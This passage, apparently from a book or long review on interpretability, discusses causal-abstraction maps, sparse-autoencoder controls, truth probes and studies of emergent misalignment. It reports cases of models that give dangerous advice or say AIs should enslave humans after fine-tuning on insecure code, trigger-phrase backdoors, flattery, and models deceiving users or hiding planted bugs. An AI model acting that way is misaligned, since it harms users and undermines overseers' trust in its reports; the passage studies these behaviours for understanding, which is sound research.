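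The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these results. The results show directly that a trained map can make up for what the network lacks. Each map for the language models was trained on a million swaps, presumably enough for it to learn to recognise the order of the names and find activations that make a random network favour one name over the other.

In their limitations section, Sutter and colleagues note that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, but that the trained maps also worked on unseen data, where maps that had only memorised swaps would have failed. However, the unseen sentences reused names from the training sentences. In a further experiment on the largest model, the test sentences had only new names, and no map worked for the random network. For the trained network, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did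 reasonably well. The maps for the random network seem to have learned something about particular names, while those for the trained network seem to have found something that the model does with any name.

### Whether a trivial match can be true

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues prefer to say that a network carries out every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, but that many of these claims explain little. On their view, explaining something means knowing what would change it and how to control it. But even a strange map provides this control, because someone who has it can set any variable in the algorithm and make the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

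In one example, the map is odd but harmless. Two clerks do the pair-matching task. The first checks whether the first pair matches, and the second looks up all four symbols in a table and gives the final answer. Neither clerk ever checks the second pair on its own, but that pair matches exactly when the two clerks give the same verdict. The office therefore has a variable for the second pair under a suitable map. Changing the variable for the first pair alone, though, would require overruling the first clerk and giving the second a new table that uses only the second pair.

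The control is real in this case because the clerks' verdicts contain the information. Control through the map in the proof is less impressive and resembles the invigilator's control of the student, because the map has to calculate the algorithm's answer before producing it.

Geiger and colleagues add that people who want an explanation are nearly always interested in cases they have not yet seen. If a child compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces by checking each pair separately, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the two directions apart. A description of the clerks doesn't support this prediction, because the second clerk's table has no entries for arrows. So the two high-level models make different predictions, although they agree on every case so far.

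### Reasons for limiting the map

The simplest limit is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Each unit in the next layer begins by adding up weighted activations, so the network can use a linear pattern immediately. Without that reason, the limit would be arbitrary, since it would serve only to exclude the strange maps. A pattern that one can decode only with an eight-layer map may be of no use to the network, although a deep network also has several layers in which to decode it.

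Sutter and colleagues provide some evidence that linear maps can tell apart two solutions when non-linear maps mostly cannot. They used a task with two equivalent solutions and trained some networks to use each. One solution checks whether A and B are both true or B and C are both true, and the other checks whether B is true along with A or C. In the second layer, linear maps were perfectly accurate for the solution a network had learned and about 75 or 65 per cent accurate for the other, depending on which solution that was. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. However, the training had forced each network to keep each of its solution's variables in a separate group of units in that layer, so linear maps were bound to do well.

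Requiring the mapping to be linear can be both too strict and too lenient. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence so that the direction of a pattern gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position, and a linear map cannot separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large language model. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task. More than one linear map may also work, just as many steering vectors can have the same effect.

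One could instead prefer the simplest map that works. With the symbols 0 and 1, the pair-matching network has 16 possible inputs, and a map that looks up every pair of runs needs 256 entries. With ten symbols, it would need 100 million. The rule "add units 1 and 2" stays the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains, though they add that compression is not enough, since a zip file compresses its contents without making them easier to understand. They also favor short explanations because a network that handles new cases has usually picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities can be described briefly.

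That argument doesn't apply to a network that has memorised its answers, and insisting on a simple account of such a network will produce a false one. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. If a linear map reaches 90 per cent accuracy and a map with eight layers reaches 100, we can't tell from those results which one describes the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require that an explanation give the right outputs through intermediate steps that match the network's activations, layer by layer. This would exclude many false explanations if we could compare steps with activations directly. But comparing a step such as "the first pair matches" with a list of numbers requires a map between them, and if any map is allowed, the steps of a false explanation will match too.

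Preferring simpler models is also useful in psychology because it lets us attribute false beliefs. Suppose the pair-matching network treats one non-matching pair as matching. Under the usual high-level model, this is an error, but a more complicated model with an exception for that pair fits the network perfectly and contains no error. Geiger and colleagues observe that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we prefer the simpler model, even though it fits less well.

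The requirement that a map work on new cases has the clearest justification, because predicting such cases is a large part of an explanation's purpose. Whether the map is linear does not matter for this purpose. According to Geiger and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) located variables in language models with linear maps and used them to predict how the models would perform on altered tasks. In one task, a model judged whether a price lay between two amounts, and an altered version might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira instead.

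It is less clear how different the new cases have to be. The maps for random Pythia models still worked on new sentences but failed on new names. A map for "the user wrote it" might work on new poems and fail on business plans. Researchers would then have to decide whether they had found the wrong map or whether the model represents authorship in two ways.

### Untrained networks as a control

The experiments with random weights suggest another requirement, that a map should work better on a trained network than on an untrained copy. The untrained copy is a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If it can't do a task, and a map fits it as well as the trained network, the fit does not come from anything the network learned. But an untrained network still passes on much of the information in its input, so a researcher may read something real from it. The comparison therefore shows how much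 of a result depends on training, but not what explains the rest.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. These are networks like the one with which Bricken and colleagues found their 4,096 features. If x is the activation vector, a sparse autoencoder looks for directions d₁, d₂ and so on such that

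x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where nearly all the amounts z are zero for any given x. Researchers use these directions, the features, to look for concepts without deciding beforehand which ones to look for.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model read passages that activated the feature, wrote a description of it, and then tried to tell from the description which marked words activated the feature. At the largest model size, it did about as well for the random copies as for the trained model, but at the smallest size it did worse for the random copies. When they replaced each word's starting vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

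The features of the random copies were interpretable because they tracked individual words, which are themselves interpretable. A random network still gives the word "bank" the same starting vector every time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "bank", and the description "the word bank" will predict that feature's activity very well. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

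Someone who finds a "flattery" feature should also look for one in an untrained copy of the network. The copy could easily have a feature for "brilliant" or "masterpiece", but it is much less likely to have one that separates flattery from deserved praise when both use the same words.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In the first version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the rest. In the second, they fixed what activates each feature. In the third, the directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These versions scored close to ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted changes to the model's output.

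The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction, far more than chance would give in a space of over 2,000 dimensions, so it could learn a good deal within the limit. The results still count against the scores, because a measure of whether an autoencoder has found the right directions should fall clearly when most of each direction is random.

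Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, each of the four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If real networks resemble these data, an autoencoder is most likely to miss whatever a model seldom represents, which might include an intention to deceive.

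The result can even depend on the random numbers used to start the autoencoder's training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, using the same data but different random starts. Only 30 per cent of the roughly 131,000 features were shared between them. They conclude that the features an autoencoder finds are one useful way of dividing up activation space, and should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. If two researchers followed the same procedure on the same model, only one of them might find a feature for flattery.

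## Explaining behaviour by parts and by training history

Suppose researchers have found the right pattern for desperation, and it still works on new prompts and names. They say the model cheated because it was desperate, and that its desperation consists of a few thousand units acting together. If they can describe those units only as the ones that make the model cheat, their explanation is circular, because it uses the units' interaction to explain that same interaction.

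### Causes and parts

There are two ways to explain a traffic jam. A causal explanation cites an earlier event, such as a lorry shedding its load at noon. A constitutive explanation accounts for what a whole does by the organised activity of its parts. The jam keeps going because each driver brakes when the car in front brakes, then takes a second or two to move off again. The jam consists of these drivers, so they are not an earlier cause of it.

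When the four-unit layer described earlier holds (2, 2, 2, 2), it holds two degrees of praise. The four values constitute the praise rather than cause it. The previous layer caused the values, and the values affect the next layer. Someone who says that the units produce the praise, which then produces a compliment, counts one state twice.

Williams and colleagues describe mechanisms as nested inside one another. One physiologist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step, while another explains it by channels that open and close in the cell. Neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues conclude that there need not be a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that we should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This gives researchers much freedom in choosing the parts, so it matters what they allow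 a part to do.

### Parts that do less than the whole

In *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) proposed explaining a capacity by breaking it down into other capacities and showing how they combine. A factory can build cars because one worker fits doors, another fits wheels, and so on, although none of them can build a car. According to Cummins, such an analysis explains more if the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and if a lot depends on how they are organised.

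Daniel Dennett used the same idea in *Brainstorms* (1978) to answer an old objection to psychology. If a little man in the head explains how people see, someone must still explain how the little man sees. Dennett replied that little men are acceptable in an explanation as long as each is stupider than the person they make up. One can replace each of them with a committee of even stupider ones, until the last have jobs so simple that a machine could do them. William Lycan added in *Consciousness* (1987) that no single level separates psychology from machinery, because whatever fills a role at one level is itself a role that something at a lower level fills.

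An analysis of the flattering model could follow this rule. Suppose one part outputs a score from 0 to 5 for a poem's quality, and another outputs 1 if the user wrote the poem and 0 otherwise. A third part adds the quality score to three times the authorship value. A fourth produces praise if the total is at least 3, and criticism otherwise.

| Poem | Quality | Authorship | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
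| Bad, by the user | 1 | 1 | 4 | Praise |
| Bad, by a stranger | 1 | 0 | 1 | Criticism |
| Good, by the user | 4 | 1 | 7 | Praise |
| Good, by a stranger | 4 | 0 | 4 | Praise |

The flattery comes from how the third part combines the quality rating with the authorship value. No part produces flattery on its own, and the quality ratings are quite strict. If this analysis is right, the user's bad poem will get the criticism it deserves when the authorship value is set to 0.

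Suppose someone says instead that one part of the model reads the message, a sycophancy module works out how to please the user, and another part writes the reply. This assigns everything that needed explaining to the module without explaining how the module does it. The explanation also fits any result, because if the model criticises a bad poem, the same person can say the module worked out that this user prefers honesty.

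Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a way to state what is wrong with this. They borrow the physicist David Deutsch's requirement that a good explanation be hard to vary, and measure it by

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this value. In the analysis with four parts, multiplying the authorship value by 1 instead of 3 would wrongly predict criticism of the user's bad poem. The story about the module can change after every reply at almost no cost.

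Researchers sometimes trace a trait to a small part of a network. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering at the Source* that three of a model's attention components, called heads, govern its persona and style. An engineer who wants to change the style now knows where to intervene, but the finding does not explain how those heads produce it. The next step would be to say what each head copies and from where.

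*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) assigns two functions to different parts of the model, and neither function amounts to having a persona. Early multi-layer perceptrons turn the words that name a persona into richer representations, and attention components in the middle layers use these representations to shape the answer.

We can always analyse a neural network into parts that have no psychological properties, because single units only do simple arithmetic. But we would learn no more about flattery from a complete list of units than Green's historian learns about revolutions from his 72 hidden units. The useful steps of the analysis lie between the units and the whole network, and an analysis that gets these steps wrong may still look convincing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams that each published a detailed mechanism for how the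 same model performs the same task, but the two mechanisms contradict each other.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) offers a test of whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. Damage to a rat's hippocampus makes the rat worse at finding its way through a maze, and putting a healthy rat in a maze changes the activity of cells in its hippocampus. A computer's power supply passes only half of the test, because unplugging it stops a model from producing flattery, but it supplies the same current whether the model flatters or criticises.

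Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) objected that nobody can change a whole without changing its parts. In the four-unit layer, one can't raise the praise from 2 to 3 while every unit stays at 2. One can change the units without changing the praise, since going from (2, 2, 2, 2) to (3, 1, 3, 1) adds a degree of French and leaves the praise at 2. An experiment can show that one thing affected another only if it doesn't also change the second thing directly. The half of Craver's test that changes the whole to see whether the parts change therefore seems to treat a single change as both cause and effect.

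Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich answered in 2021 that experimenters who seem to change the whole really change its input, for example by putting the rat in the maze. On this account, a working part is something that lies on the causal path from the mechanism's input to its output. This version suits language models well. Researchers could test the analysis of flattery with two ordinary causal experiments. They could tell the model that a stranger wrote the poem and see whether the authorship value falls, then set the value by hand and see whether the reply changes.

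### Playing a character in three steps

*Tracing the Persona Circuit* proposes an analysis of this kind for models that play a character. In this account, the model first gathers clues about the character, then combines them into a stable "character intention", and finally turns that intention into words. The paper uses this account to explain why a model playing a character such as a pirate often drifts back to the tone of a helpful assistant in a long conversation. The study found that in many cases the character signal is still present in the model but too weak to override the default. Strengthening this signal as the model wrote kept it in character more consistently and largely preserved its general reasoning.

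Gathering clues and choosing words are both simpler than playing a pirate, but the step between them could reintroduce the trait being explained. If a character intention is defined as whatever keeps the model in character, it explains nothing. It does explain something if researchers can measure it before the model replies and use a weak reading to predict that the model will drift out of character. The successful adjustment can't show by itself that the pirate signal was weak rather than absent, because adding one would probably help in both cases.

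Models can also drift away from the Assistant's role. *The Assistant Axis* found that training ties them to it only loosely, and that keeping their activations within a fixed range along the axis made their behaviour more stable. The two findings are compatible if the model follows whichever character has the stronger signal at the time.

Different personas may not use the same parts of a network. In *Persona Subgraphs*, Murugan compared eight personas in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. On average, two personas shared only 21.3 per cent of the features that either one used. Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 features of its own, concentrated in layers 21 to 24 of the model's 26. Features so close to the output may have more to do with a persona's vocabulary than with its character. If so, the personas might still share the earlier steps.

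### A workspace modelled on the human mind

A more ambitious analysis is modelled on global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness that Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can access.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that function like the contents of a global workspace. Their five criteria, taken from global workspace theory, are that the model can report these contents, bring them to mind when told to, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, and that most of its processing goes on without them. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

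They used only the first criterion to find candidates. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text. This requires an averaged version of the Jacobian described earlier,

J̄ = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer, t),

taken over 1,000 texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying J̄ by the table that converts final activations into scores for tokens gives one direction per token.

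The researchers chose these directions for their effect on words, so changing them changes what the model reports, as expected. The other four criteria are a better test. For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

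The "spider" direction might have worked only because it partly encoded the answer, "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping answers, which suggests the model used "spider" before it had worked out the number.

Some tasks did not depend on these directions. After reading a Spanish passage, the model normally named Spanish as the passage's language and García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, the model named French and Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

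The swaps show that changing a part changes the whole. Craver's test also requires the reverse, so the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The direction for "orange" became active, although the model wrote nothing about fruit.

In a stricter test, the researchers built probes for unspoken concepts without using the token directions. The token directions accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in these probes. Yet swapping that portion changed the answers to 61 per cent of 90 questions, while swapping the rest changed 28 per cent. The 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant token directions at their normal values. So the way they chose the directions can't easily explain the result.

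In this account, the workspace is more like a noticeboard than a reasoner. It makes "spider" available to other components, which look up the number of legs. If the workspace itself reasoned, using it to explain the model's reasoning would break Dennett's rule. The account still lacks the mechanism that puts things on the board, which Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified.

Researchers who take their criteria from an existing theory can't invent them to suit their results, but they can still call a partial match a match. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neural version of global workspace theory, point to several differences between the model and the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). About 25 token directions are active in the model at once,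 though many may belong to the same idea, whereas human working memory holds three or four items. The brain also sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass.

In their first draft, they asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they switched sharply to one country or the other. This is better evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because the theory predicted it. But the switch appeared in the activations as a whole as well as in the workspace, so it may be a general feature of how these networks settle on an interpretation.

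In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some of the model's representations have a privileged role but doubt that they form a single system, since directions chosen for their influence on future words were likely to have a wide influence inside the network too, perhaps each by its own route. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports reproducing the core results in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in some such space, but has no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. The evidence for what the directions do is therefore stronger than the evidence for describing them in psychological terms.

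### From insecure code to bad character

One can also explain a trait by its history. If a man fears dogs because one bit him when he was six, the explanation isn't circular, because the bite would have happened even if he had never become afraid. With a language model, researchers can also repeat the training with one detail changed.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw, with no warning about the flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code. In about 20 per cent of its answers, it gave dangerous advice or said things such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

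The experimenters also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. This model showed almost no such behaviour, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. It also mattered that the assistant in the examples seemed to be harming its user. In another version, the examples had flawed code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger phrase, and the resulting model misbehaved mainly when prompted with that phrase.

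This explanation is not circular, because the training examples contain no opinions about enslaving humans. But it leaves out how training on those examples produced such opinions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for this step. They found the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in several fields, including health, law and car maintenance.

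The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with about two million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, then steered the models with the features whose activation had increased most. One feature had a particularly strong effect. Adding it to the original model caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. In the documents used to interpret it, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of good code was enough to stop the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code.

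The researchers chose the feature partly for its effect under steering, so that effect is weak evidence that the feature's name is accurate. The quotations are better evidence because they come from text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

Other groups soon found similar effects in open models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned model and removed it from others trained on different data, which greatly reduced their misbehaviour too.

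### What the feature adds to the history

Training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice lead to the same kind of misbehaviour, though the two kinds of data have little in common. A separate history for each does not explain why the results are alike, but a feature that both make more active would. Citing only the data can therefore leave the explanation incomplete, even if the data produced the feature and the feature produced the behaviour. The data can still help predict some changes in character before training, as Anthropic showed with trait vectors.

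The feature also suggests that an earlier stage of training matters. A model can hardly learn what villains are like from a few thousand pieces of code, but it can learn this from the novels and websites in its original training data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues relied on this kind of knowledge when they studied models that had not yet been trained to chat. They described a cruel man called Alex and had the model continue a text beginning "If Alex…". Fine-tuning may therefore make an existing character more active rather than create a new one.

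The best way to find out whether the feature adds anything to the explanation is to keep the data the same and change only the feature. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) removed directions associated with unwanted concepts while training models on insecure code. The models still learned to write insecure code, but gave roughly a tenth as many misaligned answers to other questions. Their behaviour elsewhere therefore depended on which directions they could use during training as well as on the data.

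Gurnee and colleagues did a similar experiment on an already trained model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They fine-tuned it on conversations that were interrupted partway through by a request to reflect on what it was doing, which it answered with ethical principles. They did not train it to behave honestly in the conversations themselves. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on the work of an agent that had planted a software bug. In the other, the model had hidden instructions to deceive users. Higher scores mean more dishonesty.

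| Test | Original model | After training | Original, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The removed directions belonged to words such as "ethical" and "honestly" that had become more active after training. The researchers used the test prompts to select these directions, but chose them for their activity and meaning, not their effect on the scores. In the test with planted bugs, removing 176 directions cancelled most of the trained model's improvement but did not change the original model's score. The trained model had the same training history with and without these directions, so that history alone can't explain the difference in its scores.

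In the test with hidden instructions, removing 63 directions made both models more deceptive. The gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the effect of training did not depend on those directions.

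## What counts as a belief, and what beliefs explain

To tell whether a model is lying, we have to know what it believes. A model that fails to report a planted bug may be hiding it or may not have noticed it, and its report would look the same in both cases.

Economists can get people to reveal their beliefs by paying for good forecasts. Under one scheme, someone who announces a probability of x for rain receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A woman who thinks rain is 80 per cent likely can expect 84 cents if she announces 80 per cent, 80 cents if she claims to be certain, and 75 cents if she announces 50 per cent, so she expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't collect the money and may not want it. Researchers can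 read and change a model's activations far more easily than activity in a person's brain, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes.

### Conditions for a belief

They set four conditions, each of which such a mark can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | What a researcher must assume to check it |
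|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on subjects the model ought to know | That the model has true beliefs about those subjects |
| Coherence | The marks obey logic and survive rewording | Only which sentences contradict or paraphrase one another |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and people alike | The same as for accuracy, in each subject |
| Use | The model relies on the marks when it decides what to write | What the model is trying to do |

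Researchers can check coherence without assuming anything about the model's beliefs or aims. For example, anyone who is confident that the Milky Way has an even number of stars should doubt that the number is odd, even though nobody knows which it is. Coherence is a weak condition, though, because fiction can be coherent too. A probe that detected what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories would meet it, since Holmes lives in Baker Street and nowhere else. Burns and colleagues (2022) built a probe mainly on coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that it gave unreliable results when they added negations.

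The assumption behind accuracy resembles what philosophers call the principle of charity. An anthropologist learning an unknown language has to begin by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. This need not be circular, because she can later discover that a particular speaker is wrong about something.

It is harder to check whether a model uses the marks that label statements as true or false. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers change its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and it recommends a newspaper instead. If the model's goal was to keep the user dry, this change is evidence that it used the mark. A model with the goal of getting the user wet might change its advice in the opposite direction.

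Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for the more general claim that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers can check the first condition, and for grammar often the second, without assuming that the model believes anything. They can check the first by comparing activations with labelled sentences. To check the second, they can change a model's pattern for "people" from plural to singular and see whether "is" becomes more likely than "are" as the next word.

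Misrepresentation matters because it can explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, classifies the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because an internal pattern marks "waltzes" as a verb. This counts as misrepresentation only if the pattern has already been shown to stand for parts of speech, so the third condition depends on the other two. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the third condition redundant for beliefs, since anything that marks sentences as true can mark the wrong ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The mistake about "waltzes" explains BERT's classification only if it affected that classification. Researchers could test this by changing the pattern to the one for nouns and checking whether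 BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

### From the first truth probes to later ones

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on activations for sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes judged over 80 per cent of a set of common facts correctly, but none of the sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes had learned something that correlates with truth in sentences without negation but not in negated ones.

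Bürger and colleagues (2024) found a structure that could produce this failure. They concluded that models track truth along two directions, according to *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, a May 2026 draft by Friedman and Duede. One direction separates true from false sentences in general, and the other also depends on whether the sentence is negated. A layer of two units shows how this could mislead a probe.

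| Sentence | True? | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a probe is built from the two plain sentences by subtracting the activations for the false one from those for the true one. The result is (2, 2), which gives both units equal weight. This probe separates the plain sentences perfectly but gives 0 for both negated ones, so it can't distinguish the true one from the false one. If all four sentences are used, the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences is (2, 0). The probe then gives the second unit no weight and classifies every sentence correctly. Real networks must be more complicated than this example, because the early probes failed even when Herrmann and Levinstein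 included some negated sentences in the training.

In work first posted in 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth could differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. They also found clearer linear structure in larger models, and could make a model treat a true statement as false by changing its activations. Citing these results and a 2025 study of logical transformations and question answering by Bao and colleagues, Friedman and Duede suggest that later probes can overcome many of the early problems. They see evidence for accuracy and uniformity, but report that the evidence for use is unclear and that researchers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs.

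One reason for the disagreement is that truth usually coincides with other properties in the test sentences. Researchers need sentences with settled answers, so they can't include "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". A settled truth is usually also one that experts accept and anyone can look up, so a probe might detect one of these properties instead of truth.

Using truth to find beliefs is also difficult because a model can have false beliefs. Suppose a model believes the myth that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A belief probe should classify that sentence as "true", but researchers who train the probe on facts will count this as an error and try to eliminate it. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting with true beliefs and turning to false ones once the method is reliable. Researchers would then need other evidence that the model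 believes the myth, such as whether it relies on the myth when planning what a tourist on the Moon could photograph.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Board games avoid this difficulty because everyone can agree on the position. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. It nearly always proposed legal moves. They then trained probes to identify whether each square was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

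This success alone doesn't show that the network represents the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that the activations might merely preserve the list of moves, and that a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the position from that list. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations so that the probe read a different position. The network's moves changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The network also did equally well on games that began with one of the four possible openings when Li and colleagues had left that opening out of its training.

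These probes were non-linear. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board well if they labelled each disc as the opponent's or the player's about to move, instead of as black or white. To see why the labels matter, suppose one unit holds 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours".

| Disc | Player to move | Owner | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | 1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 |
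| White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | 1 |

The unit averages 0 for both black and white discs, so a linear probe cannot recover colour from it, although a linear probe for ownership is always right. A non-linear probe can recover colour by combining the unit with information about whose turn it is.

Friedman and Duede see the different results as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. Someone who had tried only linear probes for colour could have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. But researchers tried both sets of labels, and only the network's activations determined which set worked better. The choice of labels therefore limited what researchers could find, but did not affect what the network represented.

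Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that the network chooses some moves by applying thousands of separate rules to positions, whereas a person would apply a few general ones. So a network may represent its situation but reason about it very differently from a person with the corresponding belief.

### Representations, but perhaps not beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They reach the first conclusion by checking models against several theories of representation. Depending on the theory, inner states must carry information, affect behaviour, support reasoning, mirror the structure of the world or arise through selection. They count training as the relevant kind of selection.

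One of their examples bears on whether relations among patterns can fix meanings. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, an older language model trained only on text, a few names for shades of red paired with their numerical colour codes. It could then match names for blues with their codes too. The relations between colour words left open which codes they stood for, but a few links to the codes settled much of the rest, just as the birth certificate would settle the ages of Ann, Ben and Carl.

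Beliefs also have to guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models meet this requirement. Agents that write software now divide a goal into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails, which makes it natural to ascribe beliefs and desires to them. However, a user usually sets the goal, and many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. Small changes in a prompt can also change what a model does, so its behaviour might come from competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

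A language model may give different answers to different users, and there are two possible explanations for this inconsistency. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so an agent that plays chess doesn't have to share the goals of one that writes poetry. Or perhaps the model has one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and lies when that would help. The second explanation can account for any inconsistency by assuming another lie, so it needs independent evidence. Researchers could look for an internal signal that keeps marking the same statements as true while the model's answers change from user to user.

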